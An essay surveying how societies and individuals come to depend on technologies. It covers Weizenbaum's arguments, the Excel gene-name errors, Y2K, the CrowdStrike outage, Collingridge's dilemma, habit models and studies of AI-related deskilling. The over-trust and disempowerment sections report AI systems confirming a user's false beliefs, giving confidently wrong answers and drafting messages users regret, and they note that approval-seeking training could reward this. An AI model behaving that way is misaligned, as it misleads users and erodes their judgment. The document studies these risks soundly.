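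*Eliza's World* (Carr, 2008) quotes Weizenbaum's argument that a computer becomes indispensable to a structure once it is so enmeshed in it that nobody can remove it "without fatally impairing the whole structure". Weizenbaum called this virtually a tautology, but a useful one, because it reminds people that introducing a computer may be an irreversible commitment. He also made a historical claim, which is not a tautology. He argued that modern society did not need computers to survive after the Second World War, but that enthusiasts in government and business adopted them uncritically and society soon did need them, at least to survive "in the form that the computer itself had been instrumental in shaping".

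*Computer power conserves power* (2021), a blog post on the book, quotes Weizenbaum's answer to the objection that armies, banks and tax offices were growing so fast that they needed computers anyway. He agreed that the computer had arrived "just in time", but asked what it had been in time for. The engineer Jay Forrester had told the US Navy that messages moved through a human organisation too slowly for modern air warfare. The Navy could have changed the organisation instead, for example by leaving more decisions to local units. Computers let the centre keep making the decisions, so in Weizenbaum's view they protected institutions that would otherwise have had to change or might have failed. He added that managers who studied their operations to find work for a new computer often discovered large improvements that did not require one. Many then installed the computer anyway, for reasons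 such as fashion or prestige.

The point about business fits the early feasibility studies and also Cabot Bank, where reorganisation upstairs eliminated more positions than the computers did. The larger claim is much harder to test, because no big industrial country went through the post-war decades without computers. Local commanders also may not have been able to deal with jet bombers that crossed several districts in an hour.

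Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and former executive editor of Wired, replied to the passage after Weizenbaum's death in 2008. In The Technium's *The Machine That Made Us*, he replaced "computer" in the passage with "printing". The result still reads as true, and Kelly thought "writing" or "the alphabet" would have worked too. People lost much of their oral culture when they took up these technologies, but Kelly thinks they were better off. He concludes that a technology's being indispensable and irreversible is not in itself a reason to worry, and that the history of printing makes it a reason to celebrate.

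The first conclusion seems right. Hardly anyone wants to give up reading, so society's inability to give it up does little harm. The second doesn't follow, because Kelly chose technologies that nearly everyone approves of. Builders put asbestos into millions of buildings, and removing it has been slow, expensive and dangerous.

Kelly's reply also doesn't answer the question of control. If nobody chose to make printing indispensable, then printing is one more technology that people did not control, although it turned out well. Substituting printing for computers also doesn't work for Weizenbaum's claim that computers protected existing institutions, since historians usually credit printing with helping to weaken the Catholic Church. A printed book also remains readable if every press stops, whereas an office computer needs electricity, and often a network and regular updates from companies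 that its owner doesn't control.

### Changing the purpose to fit the tool

People who can't remove a tool may start to adjust their goals to fit what the tool can do, which Winner calls *reverse adaptation*. A wish to get around, for example, can turn into a wish to own a car. Winner thinks it is less common than people suppose for someone to start with a purpose, pick a tool for it, and judge the result against that purpose.

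Winner's best example is the computer-marked school test. In the 1970s, American college entrance tests could measure only what a student could show by filling in squares with a pencil. Many students spent much of their last school year practising for them. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had reported that schools would stop valuing writing unless the tests included it. Schools that had used the tests to measure students' learning were now changing what students learned to suit the tests.

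Organisations can look for new purposes too. After NASA landed people on the Moon, it proposed a space shuttle, trips to other planets and colonies in space. Winner thought the underlying argument for each was that the country should not break up such a capable team.

Winner accepts the objection that human wants have always depended on the tools available, since nobody wanted to make a telephone call before there were telephones, but he replies that modern firms stimulate needs far more deliberately than anyone did before. Even so, reverse adaptation is often hard to distinguish from people discovering that they like something new. It is easier to recognise when people gave up a practice that suited them because a tool could not handle it.

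Microsoft Excel, the most widely used spreadsheet program, turns anything that looks like a date into a date, so the human gene names SEPT2 and MARCH1 become 2-Sep and 1-Mar. Excel gives no warning, and a scientist can easily miss a few dates in a list of 20,000 genes. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) says that researchers first described the problem in 2004. It reports errors in about a fifth of the papers in 18 journals that came with gene lists in Excel.

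In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) thought the publicity might have helped. They scanned 11,117 such papers from 2014 to 2020 with improved software and found errors in 30.9%, a share that had not fallen after 2016. Biologists could use either of two free spreadsheet programs that left the names alone, or format the cells as text in Excel before pasting. But a laboratory that took these precautions still received files from colleagues who hadn't.

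The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which assigns official gene names, decided that advising people to change their settings would not solve the problem. After consulting researchers who worked on the genes, it changed SEPT2 to SEPTIN2 and MARCH1 to MARCHF1, as Tweedie, Braschi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Genenames.org*. It renamed 27 genes in all, according to *The importance of being the HGNC*. The committee normally tries to avoid such changes, because confusion over a gene associated with a disease could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

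This is a mild case of reverse adaptation. Biologists still wanted an unambiguous name for each gene and changed only the names. The committee also had a fair amount of control, because it compared the alternatives and chose one. But neither the committee nor the biologists could control how Excel worked or how thousands of scientists used it. Even the renaming was slow to take effect, since *Gene Updater* reports date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene symbols published in June 2022. In October 2023, 19 years after the first report, Microsoft let all users switch the conversion off, according to MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023). Users still have to find the setting themselves.

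### What dependence costs

The repairs for the year 2000 give a rough idea of how much organisations would pay to keep their computers running. Programmers in the 1960s often stored years as two digits because memory was expensive. In 2000, such a program would read 00 as 1900 and might treat a new loan as a century overdue. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs himself and had been proud of the space he saved. He had not imagined anyone would still be running them decades later.

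Old programs were hard to repair. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) had warned that governments and armies relied on enormous patchworks of programs that were not based on any theory anyone could explain. In the late 1990s, companies had to search millions of lines of old code for every date, and some brought programmers out of retirement to do it. The US Department of Commerce estimated in 1999 that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the problem, or about $360 per resident. The consultancy Gartner had forecast spending of $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide.

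These organisations could in theory have gone back to paper, but they paid for repairs, presumably because they believed that doing without the computers would cost more. In that sense, $100 billion is a minimum for what Americans thought it would cost to lose the machines. However, part of the money went on new systems that companies wanted anyway, and some of the repairs may have been unnecessary. The economist John Quiggin later pointed out that countries and small businesses that had prepared very little also had few serious failures. This doesn't show that the whole effort was wasted, because they may have had fewer old programs and they benefited from software that others had already repaired.

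A failure in July 2024 gives an idea of what happens when organisations suddenly lose their computers. On 19 July, the American company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software, which many large organisations run on their Windows computers. Customers' machines installed the update automatically, crashed, and crashed again when restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, one at a time.

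Microsoft estimated that the update had disabled 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, and hospitals in several countries postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The damage from such a failure therefore depends much more on what organisations use the computers for than on the proportion that fail.

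The failure also showed which old methods people could still use. Airline staff in India wrote boarding passes by hand, which was slow but worked. Delta Air Lines had no manual substitute for the software that matched crews to flights. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million.

Afterwards, people mostly discussed how to test updates better. Weizenbaum had already complained in 1972 that people who saw a danger in large computer networks asked how to make them safe but rarely asked whether they needed them. Most of CrowdStrike's customers stayed, and the company reported that it still kept about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers. They may have found it too difficult to leave, or they may have thought that protection against criminals was worth one terrible day.

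The losses of July 2024 probably overstate how hard it would be to remove a system deliberately. A company with five years' notice could hire staff, print forms and rewrite its contracts. But hardly any large organisation has tried to give up computers, so there are no good figures for what a planned removal would cost.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British researcher David Collingridge explained why it is difficult to decide early whether to keep a technology, even if waiting makes it more expensive to remove. When a technology is new, people can change it fairly easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

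Collingridge used the car as an example, as Croy (1996) describes in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted what cars would do to city air. Today the effects are easy to see, but changing cars also means changing the many things people have built around them. Collingridge called this *entrenchment*. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the knowledge tends to come late because many effects become evident only once people have put a technology into products and used it on a large scale.

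Collingridge thought people should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, since better forecasting would not solve the problem. He considered a decision easy to correct if people could discover a mistake and undo its damage quickly and cheaply, and if the damage was small. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that, in practice, a country should keep several technologies available, choose options with low fixed costs, and build many small units rather than a few huge ones. This usually means giving up some economies of scale.

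CrowdStrike has since done something similar on a small scale by releasing such updates in stages and letting customers delay them, so a bad one should reach few machines before somebody notices. This makes an individual update much easier to correct, but an airline would still find it just as hard to do without the software.

Keeping a decision reversible also costs money, and Croy objects that nobody can tell early on how much is worth paying. The university library could have gone on making cards after it bought the terminals. At ten minutes a book, this would have taken about 1,700 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. That might seem a sensible precaution in the first year, but by the tenth it would seem a waste. To decide how long to continue, the library would need to know roughly how likely it was to regret the computer, and how badly. If Collingridge is right that people can't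 predict this early on, the library has no way to work out how much to spend.

Collingridge's partial answer was that people can judge flexibility by looking at the technology itself. They can see that a large power station takes longer to build and costs more to abandon than a small one, without knowing the future demand for electricity. But as Croy points out, this shows only which option is more flexible. Whether the flexibility is worth what people give up for it still depends on how serious the mistakes turn out to be.

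Croy also thinks Collingridge drew the line between ignorance and knowledge too sharply. Someone who considered the electric car in 1990 could predict its effects much better than anyone could have predicted those of the ordinary car in 1908. Croy recommends that people develop a variety of designs when they know very little, make sure some are easy to reverse, and concentrate on the most promising ones as they learn more. This seems more practical than asking for every technology to be easy to reverse.

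The two-digit year does not fit the dilemma well, because lack of incentive was a bigger obstacle than ignorance. The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about the problem in print in 1971, when there was far less code to repair. Few people acted, because a manager who paid for the repair that year would have seen no benefit until 2000.

Sometimes those who profit from a technology also influence what people know about it. Doctors warned in the 1920s, soon after leaded petrol went on sale, that it could poison the public. Genus and Stirling note that one scientist, Robert Kehoe, dominated research on lead in the environment in the 1930s, and that his findings led to a wrong limit for safe exposure. The lead industry paid for much of this research. Governments began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021.

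## How individuals lose control through habit and lost skill

An organisation can become dependent on a computer because its staff leave and its suppliers change. A person can become dependent on a tool even if nothing else changes, because using the tool changes the person. *Habituation* is the process by which repeated use of a tool raises the wish or need for it and weakens the ability to do without it. The word covers four processes, all of which could happen to a driver who installs a navigation app:

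- **Habit formation:** The driver starts the app on every trip, even the drive to work.
- **Loss of skill:** After a few years, the driver can no longer plan a route from a map.
- **Over-trust:** The driver follows the app onto a road that is visibly flooded.
- **A shift in what feels normal:** Friends stop giving directions to their houses, and the driver stops expecting them to.

Habit, lost skill and excessive trust can occur separately. A taxi driver who knows every street may use a navigation app out of habit and still be able to find the way without it. Someone who opens the app twice a year has no habit but may trust it far too much.

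### How a habit grows

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, treat a habit as a stock, rather like water in a leaking tank. Use adds to the stock, and some of it drains away in each period:

S(t+1) = ρ(S(t) + x(t))

Here x(t) is how much a person uses a product in period t, S(t) is the habit built up by the start of that period, and ρ (rho) is the share of the total that survives into the next period. The stronger the habit, the more the person wants to use the product.

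Suppose half of the habit survives each period, so ρ = 0.5. Someone installs a video app and watches it for 1 hour a day, plus 0.4 hours for each unit of habit S, so x = 1 + 0.4S.

| Period | Habit at the start (S) | Hours a day (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 1.27 | 1.51 |
| Eventually | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The viewer's use stops growing once each period adds as much habit as fades. With ρ = 0.5, this happens when S equals x. Then x = 1 + 0.4x, so x = 1/0.6, or about 1.67 hours. The viewer ends up watching for 1 hour and 40 minutes a day without ever having decided to. If the viewer gives up the app for one period and then returns, use restarts at 1.33 hours a day and gradually rises back toward that level.

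This doesn't yet show a loss of control, because someone who takes up the piano and comes to love it follows the same curve. Allcott and colleagues note that habit formation alone is compatible with rational choice. They define digital addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems, meaning that people use more of something than they would have chosen in advance. Habit formation and self-control problems make each other worse. If temptation adds 0.3 hours a day to the viewer's use, the increase eventually reaches 0.5 hours, because the extra watching also strengthens the habit.

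### An experiment with phones

In spring 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting. The average participant spent 153 minutes a day on these six.

The economists offered a random quarter of the participants a bonus of $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. In a separate draw, they gave 60% of participants a feature for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. Most participants could get extra time after reaching a limit, but they usually had to wait 2 to 20 minutes for it.

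The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day while it was on offer. After it ended, the same people still used the apps less than the others did, by 19 minutes a day in the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day in the next three. This lasting effect is the evidence for habit. From the way it faded, Allcott and colleagues estimate that about 30% of a habit carries over from one three-week period to the next.

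Participants were not paid to set time limits, but the limits reduced their phone use by 22 minutes a day. In the final weeks, 78% still had limits tight enough to make a difference. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People would probably not pay to restrict themselves unless they expected to use their phones more than they wanted to.

Allcott and colleagues calculate that without self-control problems, people would eventually use the six apps for 48 minutes, or 31%, less per day. About half of this reduction would come directly from removing temptation, and the rest from losing the habit that the extra use builds. The 22-minute effect of the limits is a solid result because the feature was randomly assigned. The 31% is less certain because it comes from a model that predicts the effect of the limits should grow as the habit fades, but the effect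 shrank slightly. The participants were also volunteers in the first months of the pandemic.

Participants understood their habits quite well, forecasting fairly accurately that the bonus would go on reducing their use after it ended. They learned about the bonus three weeks before it began but hardly cut back in those weeks, even though doing so would have weakened the habit and made the money easier to earn. Their early reduction was about 12% of what the model predicts for people who take their habits fully into account. They passed the first of the four tests of control by foreseeing the habit, but mostly failed to choose accordingly. The limits then restored some of their ability to revise. Habit therefore seems to weaken control over phone use without destroying it, at least for adults over three months.

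### The "like" button

The strength of a habit also depends on the product's design. Newport explains in Communications of the ACM that Facebook introduced its "like" button in 2009 to solve a small problem. Many posts attracted strings of comments such as "nice!" and "great!", and the engineers worried that these crowded out longer, more interesting ones. The button let people show approval without writing anything.

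Newport argues that the button also gave people a new reason to open Facebook. They had looked in occasionally to see what their friends had posted, and now they could check whether anyone had liked their own posts. The number of likes varied unpredictably, and psychologists have found that animals press a lever more compulsively when it delivers food unpredictably. In the habit model, a button like this strengthens the effect of past use, because yesterday's post is a reason to look today. If each unit of habit added 0.6 hours to the video viewer's day instead of 0.4, use would settle at 2.5 hours instead of 1.67.

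The engineers controlled the button's design but apparently did not foresee its main effect. According to Newport, Facebook then learned how valuable this effect was and invested heavily in strengthening it, so at that point the company was clearly steering the technology. However, Newport gives no figures for how much of the change came from the button. Smartphones were spreading in the same years, so people might have checked Facebook more often anyway.

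### Losing a skill and never gaining one

A person who wants to stop using a tool may find that they can no longer do the work without it. The best-known recent evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such software. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

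*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors who began using AI in colonoscopies. Before they had AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648. A drop of this size would matter to patients, because finding more adenomas reduces the risk of bowel cancer. But the study can't establish that using AI caused the drop, because nobody assigned patients or periods at random. The patients examined without AI in the later months may have been healthier. The review found no other study that directly measured whether doctors lose skill after using AI.

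A Norwegian trial suggests the opposite. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The measure was the number of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

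| Phase | Inexperienced doctors | Experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| With AI | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| After AI | 36.3% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group, so neither group had lost skill or learned anything lasting from the software. This trial also had no comparison group, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a possible drop of about 5 percentage points. Together, the two studies make it doubtful that a few months with AI generally ruins a doctor's skill, but they can't show what ten years of use would do.

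People can also fail to learn a skill at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library new to all of them. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

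The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%, or two grades. The AI group was not significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which was probably how they learned. Finding errors is also the skill programmers need most to check AI-written code.

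Within the AI group, the four people who had the assistant write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and the two who had it write the code and then asked questions about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the differences are correlational. More curious programmers may both ask better questions and learn more.

It was also difficult to keep programmers from using AI. In the first pilot study, 35% of those in the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter warnings. They may have done it out of habit, or to earn a fixed fee more quickly.

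The largest of the recent experiments used school fraction problems. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the second, which corrected a flaw in the first, some participants had an AI assistant for 11 problems and then lost it without warning for the last three. They solved 71% of those three, compared with 77% for people who worked alone throughout. They also skipped slightly more problems, though in this experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

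The AI group probably did worse because they had missed some practice, or because they saw little reason to try when wrong answers carried no penalty and the help had just been removed. Fifteen minutes is too short for adults to forget how to do fractions. The loss was concentrated among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers, but this pattern is correlational. People who had the assistant and chose not to use it solved 89% of the final problems, while people who never had it solved 77%. This suggests that those who chose not to use it were already more able or more motivated, although Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in a short test beforehand.

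In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often, and so skipped more practice, when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Again, the participants had chosen whether to ask.

Effects outside experiments are much harder to determine. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests by competing. This evidence is also correlational, and the best programmers may simply use AI differently. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure learning but only on a small scale, while AI companies' usage records cover millions of people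 but don't measure what anyone has learned. It concludes that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

### Accepting wrong answers

People who could still do a task themselves may stop checking whether the tool does it properly. Some trust is sensible, since a user who is right 60% of the time should usually follow a tool that is right 95% of the time. Over-trust is therefore hard to study, because someone who follows good advice without thinking looks the same as someone who follows it for good reason.

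*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) avoided this problem by choosing questions that its AI system nearly always got wrong. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle a character drives. The five experiments included 3,132 people, who could always answer "I don't know".

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In another experiment, which also measured confidence, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 points. When participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, those with AI asked for its advice a little less often and got 17% right, but they still almost never said they didn't know.

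The experiments show that when an AI is wrong and nothing reveals the error, people can become less accurate and feel more certain. The figures don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary life, because Marcoccia and colleagues picked both the questions and the model to produce errors. Several newer models answered most of the same questions correctly.

Feedback makes people much less likely to be persuaded by an unreliable AI assistant. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. For some participants, the assistant argued for the wrong answer to each of the first four. If participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, this assistant persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for an assistant that had always been right.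 If they never learned the correct answers, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, and they trusted it no less than the reliable one. People who ask AI how to write a covering letter or whether to see a doctor about a rash often never learn whether the advice was good.

### A new idea of what is normal

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a problem in his field called shifting baselines. Each generation of researchers treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so they noticed only the decline since then and overlooked the much larger decline before it.

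Something similar could happen with computers. The consultants Perlow studied had come to regard answering email at night as part of the job. In the phone experiment, participants spent an average of 333 minutes a day on their phones, more than five and a half hours. Of these participants, 42% said their use was about right, and almost nobody said it was too little. They may have enjoyed it and judged correctly, but people who have owned a smartphone for ten years probably take much of their standard for "about right" from other smartphone users.

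The evidence for this process is the weakest of the four. Researchers can take away someone's AI assistant for an afternoon, but they can't restore the expectations people had before it existed. Surveys are a poor substitute because people answer them by today's standards.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, rather than testing people on a set task in an experiment. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

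They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used Claude itself to rate each conversation for three kinds:

- **Reality distortion:** for instance, the AI confirms a user's belief that a government agency is stalking them.
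- **Value judgment distortion:** the user lets the AI decide who is right or wrong, or whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user has the AI write messages to a partner and sends them unchanged, again and again.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 a day. Milder cases were much more common in some areas. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

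The harm was sometimes visible in the conversation. Some users sent a message the AI had drafted, regretted it at once, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of regretted or misguided actions in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. Most users who showed signs of false beliefs expressed no regret.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common over the year and got a higher share of thumbs up than average. A company that trained its AI only to earn approval might therefore make the problem worse, much as Facebook profited from likes. In a separate test, however, an Anthropic model that scores answers during training gave such responses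 neither clearly higher nor clearly lower scores.

All these findings are correlational. The rise may have come from changes in the AI, changes in who chose to give ratings, or users becoming more willing to discuss private matters. The ratings contain errors, and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow one person over months. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether using AI gradually makes people less able to decide for themselves. It does show that some people already let AI make very personal decisions for them, and that many of them like it.

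### Delegation that people would endorse

People who are happy to delegate a task may not have lost control of it. Someone who hands a tax return to an accountant still controls their taxes and has decided to spend the evening on something else. On this view, delegation is a loss of control only if the person would reject it after careful thought. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended a similar view of autonomy, as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them.

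Sharma and colleagues agree with much of this objection. They don't consider deference disempowering in itself, nor do they consider every lost skill disempowering. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The phone experiment also partly supports the objection. People who set time limits gave up some freedom in the evening but gained more say over their day as a whole, so control can't mean deciding everything at every moment.

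But habit can change the reflection that is supposed to justify delegating. The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox who decides that the grapes are sour. Similarly, someone who has let AI write every difficult letter for five years may conclude that writing them is a waste of time. They may be right, but they are no longer in a good position to judge. People can also endorse their reliance because they don't know how badly it serves them. The participants in the film experiments were very confident, and most would probably have defended their decision to ask the AI.

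People who endorse a choice today may also be unable to change it later, and being able to change it is the fourth test of control. The US Naval Academy had stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, presumably for the same reason that relying on GPS seems harmless. It brought the subject back in 2015 because an enemy might disable GPS. The Navy could restore the subject because enough people still knew how to teach it.

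A more useful test is whether people could stop using the tool and accept what they would lose, and whether they would notice a reason to stop. They can check the first, at least roughly, by going a month without the tool, and the second by comparing some of its answers with the truth.

People can see a reason to use a technology less and still struggle to do so. More than half of the participants in the phone experiment said they used their phones too much, but they found it difficult to cut back without help. An experienced doctor can switch off the colonoscopy software at any time, but won't notice a missed adenoma, because the examination looks the same as one of a healthy bowel. Only the clinic's records would reveal a decline. A programmer who has always worked with AI may have both problems, with no earlier skill to return to and too little experience with errors to see when the AI's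 code is wrong.

Whether people have lost control of a technology depends on how much harder it has become to give up through use. People with poor eyesight would be unwilling to give up their glasses, but nobody thinks they have lost control. Their glasses didn't make their eyes worse, so going without would be about as hard as it was before they got them. Sometimes stopping has become harder because other people have changed. Some students, for example, would leave TikTok only if the others left too, and personal discipline can't make leaving easier for them.

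Passing this test doesn't mean a person is better off, and keeping control can have drawbacks. A clinic could have its doctors do every tenth colonoscopy without AI, which would preserve their skill and show whether it was slipping. Going by the Norwegian figures, inexperienced doctors would then find a polyp in about 8 fewer patients per 1,000.

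## Whether technologies can be refused or redirected

A clinic that has its doctors do every tenth colonoscopy without AI keeps some control over software it has already accepted. Refusing a technology altogether or redirecting it is more ambitious, and some writers think nobody can do either for long. Much of their evidence comes from the history of invention.

### Inventions that several people make at once

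Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers on the telephone with the US patent office on 14 February 1876, a few hours apart. Four astronomers independently discovered sunspots in 1611. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 cases in which people had independently made the same discovery or invention. If several people independently reached the same result at about the same time, stopping one of them would only have changed who got the credit.

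*Convergence* (Kelly, 2010) describes a larger collection of 1,546 cases, which the psychologist Dean Simonton compiled by merging Ogburn and Thomas's list with others. Simonton counted how many people had made each discovery, and the counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many rare events happen independently. Kelly infers that who finds what is close to random, as one would expect if the discoveries were inevitable.

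But a Poisson distribution also implies that people miss some discoveries. Suppose each idea ripe for discovery gets one discoverer on average. The chance that it gets exactly k discoverers is then e⁻¹/k!, so 37% of these ideas get none, 37% get one, and 26% get two or more. A historian would find many multiple discoveries but no record of the 37% that everyone missed.

A list of examples can't show how common multiple discovery is, so Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that also counted the discoveries only one person made. In a 1966 survey of nearly 2,000 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If their projects were half finished on average, about 2.5% of projects would end that way. Among structural biologists, who deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, the figure was 2.9%.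 Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office settled only 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, or about 0.02% of patents.

If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2 to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so for 20 years is 54 to 67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). So if an ordinary paper had never been written, its idea might well have gone unpublished for two decades. Important ideas attract more people, and if the rate is 10% a year, the chance that nobody publishes the idea for 20 years falls to 12%. These rates may all be too low, because researchers who hear that a rival has finished usually drop the project and leave no record of it.

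Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases, more than one person or team had worked on the invention or described a version that could plausibly have worked. In 72 cases (38%), more than one had succeeded or come close. That share is high, but well below the "almost all" that the legal scholar Mark Lemley gives for significant technologies in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. Part of the difference may come from what each counts as the same invention. Potter also found it hard to tell whether inventors had worked independently.

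We can infer much less from simultaneous invention about a technology's form, timing and use. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States separately found the formula for working out when a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. Kelly reports that they wrote it in different ways and that four of them mostly treated it as theory. Only two built it into their experiments, and one of those made the atomic bomb. Kelly thinks the electric light bulb was inevitable, but not any particular design.

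The timing of discoveries can vary by decades even in mathematics, where nobody has to build anything. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had been a puzzle for 20 years, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy concludes in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that policy can probably have a large effect on the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones tend to appear eventually. *Progression of the Inevitable* acknowledges that proving this would require running history again.

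This evidence also concerns only invention. It gives good reason to doubt that anyone can stop a technology by stopping an inventor, but hardly any reason to think that buyers or governments can't refuse the technology once it has been invented.

### "The future of AI is already written"

In 2025 three researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Fortune reports that they came from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress. That year Mechanize published an essay, "The future of AI is already written", which claims that "humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone decides.

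The essay compares technology to the tech tree in the strategy game Civilization, where each invention unlocks others, and argues that people discover this tree rather than design it. (According to Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, the game's designer, Sid Meier, reportedly put the tree together after cursory research, meaning to replace it later, but kept it because it was fun.) Besides simultaneous invention, the essay cites as evidence that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated farms, street grids, currency and tax officials after 10,000 years of separation.

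Mechanize accepts that countries have restricted nuclear power, but says this was easy because they could burn coal or gas instead. It considers nuclear weapons a better test because nothing else does what they do. Many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Mechanize expects AI that replaces workers to be as hard to resist, because it will eventually outcompete AI that only assists them. In its view, people can choose only whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

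Luke Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI to assist individuals, replied to the essay in October 2025 with *Technocalvinism*. He points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts, although the Maya built a paved road more than 60 miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals, but they could have pushed handcarts. Drago also notes that the essay starts with a claim about all technologies and later narrows it to those that offer a decisive advantage. If a technology counts as not decisive whenever people refuse it, no evidence could refute the claim.

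This last objection seems right, though Mechanize could answer it by saying in advance how large an advantage has to be. Drago's positive examples are less convincing as evidence of refusal, because they show that people can make a technology arrive sooner. Governments paid for solar panels long before they were competitive, and for Moon rockets that had no commercial market. Solar power is now cheap, but the world still burned a record amount of coal in 2024.

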